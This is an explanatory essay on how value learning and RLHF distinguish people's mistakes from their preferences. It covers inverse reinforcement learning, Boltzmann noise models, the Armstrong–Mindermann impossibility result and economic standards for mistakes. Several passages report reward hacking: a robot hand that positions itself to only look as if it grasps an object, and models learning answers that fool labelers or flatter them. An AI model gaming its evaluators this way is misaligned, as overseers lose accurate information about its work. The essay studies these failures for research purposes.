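# Separating a demonstrator's mistakes from their preferences in value learning

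## What is the difference between a mistake and a preference?

Value learning is the task of inferring what people want from their behavior or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. The field exists because people struggle to specify what they want in a form that a machine can optimize. Driving is a standard example. A good driver trades off speed, comfort and distance to the car ahead, but nobody can state exactly how much weight each should get. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning such trade-offs from an expert's demonstrations instead.

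In value learning, a system learns a reward function, which gives each state, action or output a number for how good it is. The system infers this function mainly from demonstrations and feedback.

A demonstrator is a person or program that performs a task while a system records each situation and the action taken in it, such as the signals to a car's steering wheel and brake. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from that record, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that scores well. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), they assumed that the demonstrator behaved optimally, but they still had to deal with the many reward functions that fit the same behavior. For instance, a function that gives every outcome the same reward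 fits any behavior.

People can give feedback on a task without performing it. A labeler, a person who rates or compares items such as AI outputs, looks at two attempts and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed labelers pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They used the comparisons to fit a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to predict which output people prefer. With about an hour of this feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Training a second model to score well on the reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

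Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training of language models with this method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's request. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that score higher. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model because the reward model is imperfect and unrestrained optimization will exploit its weaknesses.

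RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers also train models directly on the result of the check. They still use RLHF for matters of style and judgment, where no such check exists. For these matters, they also have no answer key to distinguish a labeler's mistakes from the labeler's preferences.

### Two examples

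A driver who brakes late at a red light may have slow reflexes, may have misjudged the distance, or may like to brake hard. Similarly, a labeler who picks the shorter of two answers may have misread the longer one, missed a factual error in the shorter one, or preferred brevity. In each case, all three explanations fit the recorded behavior, but the correct inference about the person's preferences depends on which one is true.

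| What the person did | Why | What the system should learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Braked late | Slow reflexes | Brake earlier, by the length of the driver's delay |
| Braked late | Misjudged the distance | Measure the gap correctly and brake where the driver would have braked on seeing it correctly |
| Braked late | Likes hard braking | Brake late |
| Picked the shorter answer | Misread the longer one | Draw no conclusion about length |
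| Picked the shorter answer | Missed a factual error in it | Avoid the error, and perhaps still keep answers short |
| Picked the shorter answer | Prefers brevity | Write shorter answers |

Correcting for a mistake requires knowing what kind of mistake it was. A driver who reacts half a second late travels an extra 10 meters at 20 meters per second and an extra 5 at 10 meters per second, so the correction grows with speed. A driver who misjudges distances only at dusk needs a correction only at dusk. The labeler who missed the factual error still read both answers, so the label carries some information about which one they would have preferred if both had been true. We cannot tell from behavior alone which row of the table applies.

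There is some evidence for the driving example. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. On a later day, each student was driven around in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and the student's own, disguised. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the students preferred more defensive driving than their own. On each task, at least 80 percent chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but about half or more were wrong about which style was closest.

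A study of fifteen students in a simulator without motion is weak evidence. But Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a moving simulator in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, and the 32 drivers who finished that study also favored a more passive style. The study could not confirm that people like a car that imitates them. Neither result shows that the participants drove badly by their own standards, since people may want different things as passengers than as drivers. Either way, a system that copied their driving would have given many of them a ride they liked less.

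### Kinds of mistake

In a slip, a person knows what they want and how to get it, but does something else. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may have picked up the wrong pill, which would be a slip. They may also believe that the drug works. Or they may want its side effects, in which case taking it is not a mistake.

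Lack of skill is different, because the person is trying to do the right thing but cannot. In a pilot for Basu and colleagues' experiment, one driver stopped too early at an intersection because the simulator's brake was stiff. Skill also changes with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a demonstrator whose estimate of the rewards starts wrong and approaches the truth over time, so a beginner's choices are poorer evidence than the same person's later choices.

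People can act sensibly on false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a cafe that has closed. A learner that assumed the person knew it was closed would conclude that they wanted a walk. Labelers also act on false beliefs when they cannot see enough. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged two-dimensional images of a robotic hand reaching for an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it looked as if it were grasping the object.

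Systematic biases are regular errors in judgment that persist even when people have the relevant facts. The best-known example concerns Linda, a fictional former student activist. After reading about her past, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the case to separate the preference a person expresses from the one they would express without the bias. In their medical example, a physician who sees asthma on the chart may discount later signs of heart failure.

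Two further kinds of mistake mostly concern labelers. One is inattention, which Casper and colleagues point out employers can unintentionally encourage, since they often pay by the item and this rewards haste. The other is misunderstanding the instructions. A labeler told to choose the safer answer may take this to mean the less committal one, and will then favor evasive replies regardless of how good they think those replies are. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional labelers follow their instructions or their own values, so even a careful label may not reflect what the labeler personally likes.

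### Noise and systematic error

For a learner, the cause of a mistake often matters less than whether it repeats. Noise is random variation in choices or labels that would not recur if the person chose again, while a systematic error recurs in the same direction. Slips are mostly noise, while false beliefs, biases and misunderstood instructions mostly cause systematic errors. Inattention can cause either, since a labeler who has stopped reading may click at random or always click on the longer text.

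Most methods of value learning begin with a model of noise called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with random errors that shrink as the stakes grow. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the chance that a person picks option c from a set of options as

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are completely random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues show that the formula covers demonstrations and comparisons alike. In a comparison, the set holds the two items on the screen. In a demonstration, it holds everything the demonstrator could have done, and the learner has to guess what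 that was.

With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))).

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Adding ten points to both answers' rewards changes nothing, because only the gap matters. A learner also can't estimate β separately from the rewards if it sees only choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the learner would need to know some of the rewards already.

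Suppose the longer answer is worth 2 to every labeler and the shorter one 1, with β at 1. Each labeler then picks the longer answer with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. If the gap in value were 3 instead of 1, the probability would be about 95 percent.

If 1,000 labelers compare the two answers, about 731 pick the longer one and 269 pick the shorter one by mistake. The learner inverts the formula by taking the natural logarithm of 731/269 and gets 1.0, which is the true gap. More than a quarter of the labels are wrong, but they help the learner because it estimates the size of the gap from their share. If all 1,000 labelers had agreed, the formula would have put no upper limit on the gap.

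If the only change is that the shorter answer contains a factual error no labeler notices, an answer worth 1 looks to all of them like an answer worth 3. The apparent gap is now −1, and only 27 percent pick the longer answer. With 100 labels, the learner estimates a gap of −1, give or take about 0.23. With 10,000 labels, the estimate is still −1, give or take 0.02, so the extra labels make it more precise but no closer to the true gap.

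Averaging over many people removes noise because independent errors in opposite directions cancel, as when some drivers overestimate distances and others underestimate them. It cannot remove an error that everyone shares, and Casper and colleagues warn that labelers' mistakes can be correlated. Every driver takes some time to react, for example, so the average over a thousand drivers still includes a delay.

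Steinhardt and Evans give an example of a systematic error misleading a learner that allows only for random noise. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. One learner assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days in which she relaxes, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does the work, it attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A second learner allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to effort required immediately. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

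How much this matters in practice is debatable. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behavior. By contrast, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in experiments that a noise model with a well-chosen β approximates many known biases, and that the serious errors come from setting β too high, which treats people as more rational than they are. A lower β makes a learner more cautious about each choice, but it cannot help in the example of the unnoticed factual error, because the shorter answer stays ahead at every positive value of β.

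### Two ways to go wrong

A learner can copy an error as if it were a value. A self-driving car might brake late because its teacher had slow reflexes, or a language model might give short, wrong answers because labelers did not catch the errors. RLHF can make this worse than plain imitation would, because its last step trains the model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, including the answers that most reliably fool labelers. Lambert lists flattery and wordiness among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

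The learner can also mistake a preference for an error and discard it. In the earlier example, 731 of 1,000 labelers chose the longer answer. We assumed that they all wanted the same thing and that 269 chose the shorter answer by mistake. But the count would be the same if 731 firmly preferred the longer answer and 269 firmly preferred the shorter one. A single Bradley–Terry model fits both cases with the same gap of 1.0, and training then pushes towards longer answers for everybody. Labelers disagree often enough for this to matter, and Casper and colleagues object that standard methods treat such differences as noise, so the majority's preference prevails.

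The more readily a learner treats odd choices as mistakes, the fewer errors it tends to copy, but the more often it overrules people who meant what they chose.

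## Can behavior alone reveal which choices were mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavior is enough for a learner to work out how reliable a person is. A learner that knew this could avoid both errors, because it would know which odd choices to discount. Without it, the learner has to start with an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do, and different assumptions lead to different conclusions about what they want.

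### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behavior by a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The person's reward function, R, takes values between −1 and 1. The planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It includes all of the person's skill, biases, false beliefs and lapses. A grandmaster and a beginner may both want to win at chess and differ only in their planners.

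The learner observes a person's policy π and tries to infer their reward function R. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and reward function would do exactly what the observed person does. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner is given the whole policy, so it can predict the person perfectly and would gain nothing from watching them for longer.

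Even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π and reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with π.

The proof is this short because nothing yet restricts the planner. If we fix the planner first, we can usually infer something about the reward from behavior. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality has fixed its planner up to the value of β, and only has to find the rewards that would produce the observed choices.

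### Cake or salad

Suppose a person always takes cake when offered cake or salad. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit this behavior. A greedy planner takes the option with the highest immediate reward, so it takes cake if the person likes cake. An anti-greedy planner takes the option with the lowest immediate reward, so it takes cake if the person dislikes cake. An indifferent planner takes cake regardless of the rewards, so the rewards can all be zero.

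| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Predicted choice | What an assistant should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Cake | Salad |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either, since neither is better |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate. The last two are implausible accounts of a human being, but more sensible pairs conflict in the same way. Perhaps the person values their health, so salad is worth 1 and cake 0, but their planner adds 2 to anything sweet within reach. Cake then scores 2 against salad's 1, and the person takes it. This pair also predicts cake every time, but an assistant that accepted it would serve salad.

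A reader's comment on Armstrong's later essay about the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, gives a less comfortable example. We might decide that a heavy coffee drinker would rather drink less and can't manage it. But people who try heroin tend to want more of it, so a learner could decide by similar reasoning that everyone wants heroin and that abstaining is the mistake. Most of us reject the second inference because of what we already believe about drugs and people, since the record of who took what is consistent with both inferences.

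### How badly an assistant can do

An assistant that doesn't know the reward function might still look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. But there is a limit to how far such a policy can reduce regret, which is the reward the best policy would have got minus the reward the assistant's policy gets.

Suppose the assistant chooses ten lunches for a person who gets a reward of either 1 from each cake and 0 from each salad, or the reverse. If the assistant serves cake k times, its regret is 10 − k for a cake lover and k for a salad lover. These add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. The maximum possible regret is 10, so no choice of lunches can guarantee a regret below half the maximum.

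The general proof has the same form. Everitt and colleagues gave it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a machine whose reward signal might be wrong in any way. They let rewards run from 0 to 1 and pair each reward function R with its opposite, 1 − R. Over t steps, a policy that earns G under R earns t − G under the opposite. Let M be the most that any policy could earn under R and m the least. The policy's regret is M − G under R and G − m under the opposite. These add up to M − m, the greatest regret possible under R, so the larger of the two is at least half of that. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret possible under any of the reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to planners, since an unknown planner can distort a person's preferences as thoroughly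 as a broken sensor can distort a reward signal.

The bound concerns only the worst case, so the cake hater matters as much as the cake lover. An assistant that thought cake lovers were a hundred times more common would serve cake and usually be right. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published the paper, thought this theorem added little to the earlier one and that the argument about simplicity was the important contribution. That argument concerns whether a learner could get such odds about people's preferences from a general preference for simple explanations.

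### Why simplicity does not settle it

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, but scientists still make good predictions by using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. When someone eats cake, we might expect the razor to favor the explanation that they are a greedy cake lover over some elaborate explanation in which they hate cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A learner with a simplicity prior initially gives shorter descriptions higher probability, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

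Their argument starts from the simplest compatible pair, (p, R). A short instruction, "apply p to R", turns this pair into the policy π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent pair returns π whatever the reward, and sets every reward to zero. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to every other action, then picks the action with the highest reward. So each degenerate pair is at most a fixed number of bits, c, longer than the simplest pair, however complicated the person is.

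They also show that simplicity cannot reliably tell a reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If someone wants health and friends but pursues them clumsily, the negated account is that they want illness and loneliness and consistently plan against those wishes. Writing down the negated account takes two extra minus signs, one on what the person wants and one on how they plan.

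These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest pair in complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the true pair is further away. Their main reason is that a realistic planner must contain a lot of detail about human error. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A planner that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, while the degenerate pairs need none of this detail. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

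This part of the case is weaker. The true pair's complexity doesn't count against it under Occam's razor if the policy is just as complicated, and the policy already includes every purchase that the irrelevant digits influenced. If brains contain something like wants and a mechanism for pursuing them, the shortest description of everything a person does might include that mechanism. The true pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, which have to contain a copy of the policy, would be slightly longer.

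How much that would help depends on c. A two-bit advantage gives odds of only four to one, while twenty bits give about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann give no value for c. They say it should be intuitively low in a "reasonable" programming language, but concede that there is no settled definition of such a language. In a language designed for the purpose, the program "0" could stand for the true pair, and every other pair could take millions of characters. The same NIPS reviewer, reading an earlier draft, objected that c could be large and asked for an upper limit.

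However, choosing a language because it favors the true pair requires already knowing which pair is true. The negated pair is also harder to dismiss than the others, since two minus signs add little length to a description in any language that people actually use. No observation can change the odds that the prior assigns between compatible pairs, because they all predict the same behavior.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing slow programs would account for a brain's need to act quickly, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores, but it doesn't disadvantage the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't disadvantage that pair either, because its rewards are all zero, and requiring a simple planner favors the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all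 three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a combination that used the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

We could apply the same trick to physics by replacing the laws of nature with a list of everything that ever happens. In his later essay, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can use either theory, he argues, because both give the same predictions. With preferences, the choice matters even though the predictions agree, because an AI system that maximizes R will do very different things depending on which R it has.

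### Why more environments do not help

A more familiar ambiguity in IRL is that different preferences can explain the same behavior, and more observation can reduce it. A commuter who always takes the coast road may enjoy the sea or may find that road faster. If the commuter keeps taking it after roadworks slow it down, that is some evidence that they enjoy the sea.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this kind of ambiguity from a harmless one. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the starting point have changed. They then prove that a learner that can design the environments needs only a small number of them to remove all other ambiguity, except that a constant reward still fits any behavior.

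Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show a similar result for a demonstrator who makes random errors, choosing by the Boltzmann formula applied to the long-run value of each action. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so they supply only 20 independent numbers, and 10 unknowns remain even with unlimited data. If the learner also sees the same demonstrator, with the same rewards, in a sufficiently different environment, it can recover all the rewards up to a constant.

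Both results assume that the learner knows the planner, the model that turns rewards into behavior. Amin and Singh assume an optimal demonstrator, and Cao and colleagues assume one who follows a known formula with a known amount of noise. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) likewise defines whether two reward functions are distinguishable for a given planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, however, is about which planner is correct.

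New environments can't remove the ambiguity. Suppose an experimenter moves the cake further and further away to find out how far the person will walk for it. The distance measures how much the person likes cake if they are pursuing what they like, but how much they dislike it if their planner is the negated one. Because (−p)(−R) = p(R) holds in every environment, the two accounts predict the same behavior in every possible experiment.

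### Asking people and looking inside

If the learner asks people which choices they regret, their answers are also behavior, which the policy already includes. Someone may say "I regret the cake" because they regret it, because they are being polite, or because they would say it whatever they felt, and a planner can produce the same words in each case. To use the statement as evidence, the learner has to assume that people are usually sincere and usually right about themselves. That assumption is sensible, but it is about planners, and behavior can't establish it.

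Information about how a person reaches a decision can reveal things that their behavior does not. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want the opposite, to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner.

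We would still have to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented Bob, and nobody has labeled the brain that way. Even a complete, fully labeled description of the mechanism may not settle the question. In an earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine programmed only to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing another. The switch may have overridden what the machine wanted, freed it to do what it wanted all along, or changed what it wants. For a person, the equivalents would be, respectively, coercive brain surgery, release from a tedious social obligation, and a change of taste.

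### Where the missing assumption comes from

People recognize each other's mistakes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorems apply to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational and which desires are likely. The argument is a version of David Hume's claim that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be.

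The agreement shows that people share assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct. The agreement is also incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison that found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations for the same behavior, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which answer to a betting puzzle was rational. Some participants changed their minds when they heard an argument for one side.

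In practice, researchers choose an assumption about how people's choices relate to their preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL and the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. They find that both assume people maximize expected reward, with random shocks to account for behavior that this doesn't explain. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* relaxes the assumption of reward maximization, and assumes only that the demonstrator is still learning and improves in a certain way. Its guarantees depend on the kind of improvement assumed, and it proves that under some assumptions no guarantee is possible. Other researchers build particular biases into their model of how the person plans.

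The assumption can also come from another kind of data. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behavior alone is not enough and add examples of behavior for which the reward is already known. For instance, if a researcher tells people to steer a simulated car around obstacles, any collision is a mistake. A neural network trained on enough such examples can learn to predict the reward directly from behavior, without a model of how people plan. The method scored close to the maximum on an existing test of learning from flawed behavior, and in simulated robot tasks it recovered about as much information about the reward as the bad demonstrations contained.

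Learning how people err from tasks with a known reward works only if they err the same way in the new task. That assumption is easiest to defend when the new task closely resembles the old ones. When the question is what someone wants from their career or diet, no assigned goal provides a known reward, so somebody would first have to decide which of that person's choices were mistakes.

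## By what standard does a choice count as a mistake?

We need a standard to decide which of someone's choices were mistakes. Economists and philosophers have proposed several: what the person would choose if they were well informed and reasoned well, what they endorse on reflection or later regret, what they choose when nothing distorts the choice, and what they have said their goals are.

These standards can conflict even in a familiar case. Ruth smokes ten cigarettes a day. She tells her friends that she wants to quit, but she buys a new pack every second evening. Is buying the pack a mistake?

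### Informed choice

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those shown in behavior, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi thought the final test of what is good for someone must be their own wants. He argued that when we say someone wants something bad for them, we can only mean that it conflicts with what they want at some deeper level.

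If Ruth believes her brand is harmless and would stop if she learned otherwise, her smoking is a mistake by this standard. If she already knows the risks, the answer depends on which state of mind is best for making the choice. Craving is a strong emotion, so we might trust her judgment more when she isn't craving. But at those times she may underestimate how miserable quitting will be.

Nobody can observe what Ruth would want under ideal conditions, so anyone who applies this standard has to predict it. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude sadism, envy and malice when adding up what the members of a society want, even if those were people's true preferences. That is a moral judgment about which preferences should count, and it doesn't make the excluded preferences mistakes.

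### Reflection and regret

We could instead ask Ruth which of her motives she accepts. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post about AI systems that infer what people want, proposes that an influence on someone's choices should count as a bias only if the person regards it as one. If Ruth wishes her cravings did not affect what she buys, a system following this rule would discount them.

Under the rule, a choice can look irrational from the outside without counting as a mistake. The post gives the example of a diner who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If someone else had already taken the largest piece, the diner would have taken the third-largest instead. The diner's choice depends on a piece they never intended to eat. Many people would call that irrational as a general habit, but the diner would stand by the choice.

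What people endorse can depend on how we ask. Ruth might disown her cravings when a doctor asks about her lungs, and defend them when her sister asks about their ten minutes together on the balcony. The post warns that an AI system could influence the answers through its choice of questions, and suggests relying on evidence the system could not have affected, such as the person's behavior over the previous year. Addiction is also difficult because some addicts want to continue but would never have wanted to become addicted. For example, a smoker who is content today might have been horrified at fifteen by the prospect of becoming addicted.

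What a person regrets also changes from moment to moment. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes Joe, who buys cake in a cafeteria and deeply regrets it when he looks in the mirror. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Ruth may regret her cigarettes when she coughs at night, and regret leaving them at home when her colleagues go outside for a break. If we count only the first regret, we have already assumed that smoking is the mistake.

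### Choice without distortion

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rely on the choices people make but set some of them aside. They separate the options from the conditions of the choice, such as its timing or which option is the default. These conditions may affect what someone picks but are not supposed to affect how good the result is. One option ranks above a second if the person never picks the second when both are available. Where choices conflict, they leave the ranking open.

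To close some of these gaps, they remove "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood the options through a failure of attention, memory or forecasting. They define a mistake as a choice made in suspect conditions that conflicts with the person's choices in sound ones. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. Their choices when they are paying attention are better evidence of what they want.

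Bernheim and Rangel apply the same reasoning to addiction. Citing neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They would therefore infer the user's preferences from choices made away from those cues, such as commitments made in advance. If Ruth refuses to keep cigarettes at home but buys them at the kiosk where she always lights up, the kiosk purchases are mistakes by this standard. If she also orders cartons online when no such cue is present, the standard gives no grounds for calling her smoking a mistake.

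This lets researchers investigate part of the dispute by studying how the brain works, but someone still has to decide what counts as a distortion. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as a legitimate influence because it affects how much good a meal does. Craving might seem similar, since a cigarette relieves it, so the strength of Ruth's desire would not be enough reason to discount her purchases. Their case for doing so depends on the claim that cues make her forecasts wrong.

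### Stated goals

Ruth has said that she wants to quit, so buying cigarettes is a mistake by the standard of her stated goals. This standard is easy to apply and requires no account of ideal conditions. However, she may have said it to please her friends. She also has other goals, such as spending time with her sister, and has never said how she ranks them. Even if her goal of quitting is sincere, she could resolve the conflict by giving up either cigarettes or the goal, and the conflict alone doesn't determine which she should give up.

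The following table applies the standards to three versions of Ruth.

| Ruth's situation | Informed choice | Reflection and regret | Choice without distortion | Stated goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks her brand is harmless and would stop if she knew better | Mistake | Mistake, once she learns the facts | Mistake | Mistake if she has said she wants to stay healthy |
| Knows the risks, wants to quit, keeps no cigarettes at home, buys them at the kiosk | Mistake if craving clouds her judgment | Mistake if she disowns the craving | Mistake | Mistake |
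| Knows the risks, says she wants to quit, calmly orders cartons on Sundays | Probably not a mistake | Mistake if she regrets it on reflection | No evidence of a mistake | Mistake |

### Where the standards agree and where they part

The standards mostly agree about slips and factual errors. Someone who picks up the wrong pill, or walks to a cafe that has closed, would have acted differently with more attention or better information. They failed to get what they set out to get, and will probably regret it.

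They disagree much more about impatience. Suppose someone prefers the healthier of two snacks when choosing a day ahead, but the less healthy one when it is time to eat. Bernheim and Rangel describe two opposing views of such reversals. On one view, the earlier choice is the better guide because temptation has not yet interfered. On the other, the earlier choice is too detached, because people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. Asking the person which choice they would rather follow doesn't settle the dispute, because they would have to answer in advance, and the dispute is about whether choices made in advance deserve more weight. Deciding how much weight that answer deserves would require a further answer, and so on without end.

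Choices involving risk raise a similar problem. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain money in the first case and the chance at the larger prize in the second.

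Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, these two choices are inconsistent. Let u be the value of $500,000 and v the value of $2.5 million, and let winning nothing have value 0. Taking the certain money implies that u > 0.10v + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10v. Taking the larger prize in the second case implies that 0.10v > 0.11u.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had set out a version of the theory, made both of these choices himself. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes on a hundred numbered lottery tickets, changed his second choice, and concluded that he had corrected an error. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out that he could have restored consistency by changing the first choice instead. The theory rules out the combination but doesn't show which choice was the mistake.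 It is also hard to blame a false belief, since people know all the probabilities when they choose.

To decide whether a religious choice is a mistake, we may first have to decide whether the belief behind it is true. Suppose someone fasts because they believe that God requires it. If we judge the fast by what they would do knowing all the relevant facts, we need to know whether God requires it. If we judge it by what they endorse, or by their stated goals, the fast is not a mistake, and an atheist can agree.

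Aesthetic choices are easier to classify if we separate ends from means, as Bernheim does in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, but it contains pears. Her mistake is about the box, which is only a means to the fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioral economics has exposed many mistakes of this kind, but none about which fruit Norma should like. By the same reasoning, buying a forged painting in the belief that it is genuine is a mistake, but liking an ugly painting is not. A religious fast is harder to classify because the person may value it for its own sake, as a means to salvation, or both.

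### Is there a consistent set of preferences underneath?

Economists who try to correct people's choices for error often call the result purified preferences. Infante and colleagues argue that this practice treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, removing the shell's effects would reveal what the inner agent wanted. They object that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent, and that correct reasoning may not produce a complete and consistent set of preferences.

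To show why, they return to Joe in the cafeteria, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes and feelings but with perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But those facts may not determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, and neither does Joe.

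They also discuss an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug asked for a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether the sellers asked too much or the choosers valued it too little.

Despite their critique, Infante and colleagues accept that consumers who buy the same energy on a more expensive tariff are making a mistake, because everyone can rank the tariffs by price. They even allow that a model with a reflective system and an automatic one may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Ruth is therefore a relatively favorable case for purification.

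Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He thinks we can sometimes identify them from ordinary evidence. If someone generally cares about their health and deeply regrets their sugar binges, we can infer that health matters more to them than sweets, without imagining an inner agent. Infante and colleagues answered this example with the story of Joe at the mirror, which shows that regret alone is weak evidence. But someone who regrets their binges in nearly every setting, including the cafeteria, would be a stronger case for Hausman.

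A defender could also drop any claim about hidden psychology and define purified preferences as the consistent set that differs least from what the person actually thinks and wants. This would work when one small change removes the inconsistency, but it gives no unique answer when two changes are equally small, as they may be for Savage's gambles.

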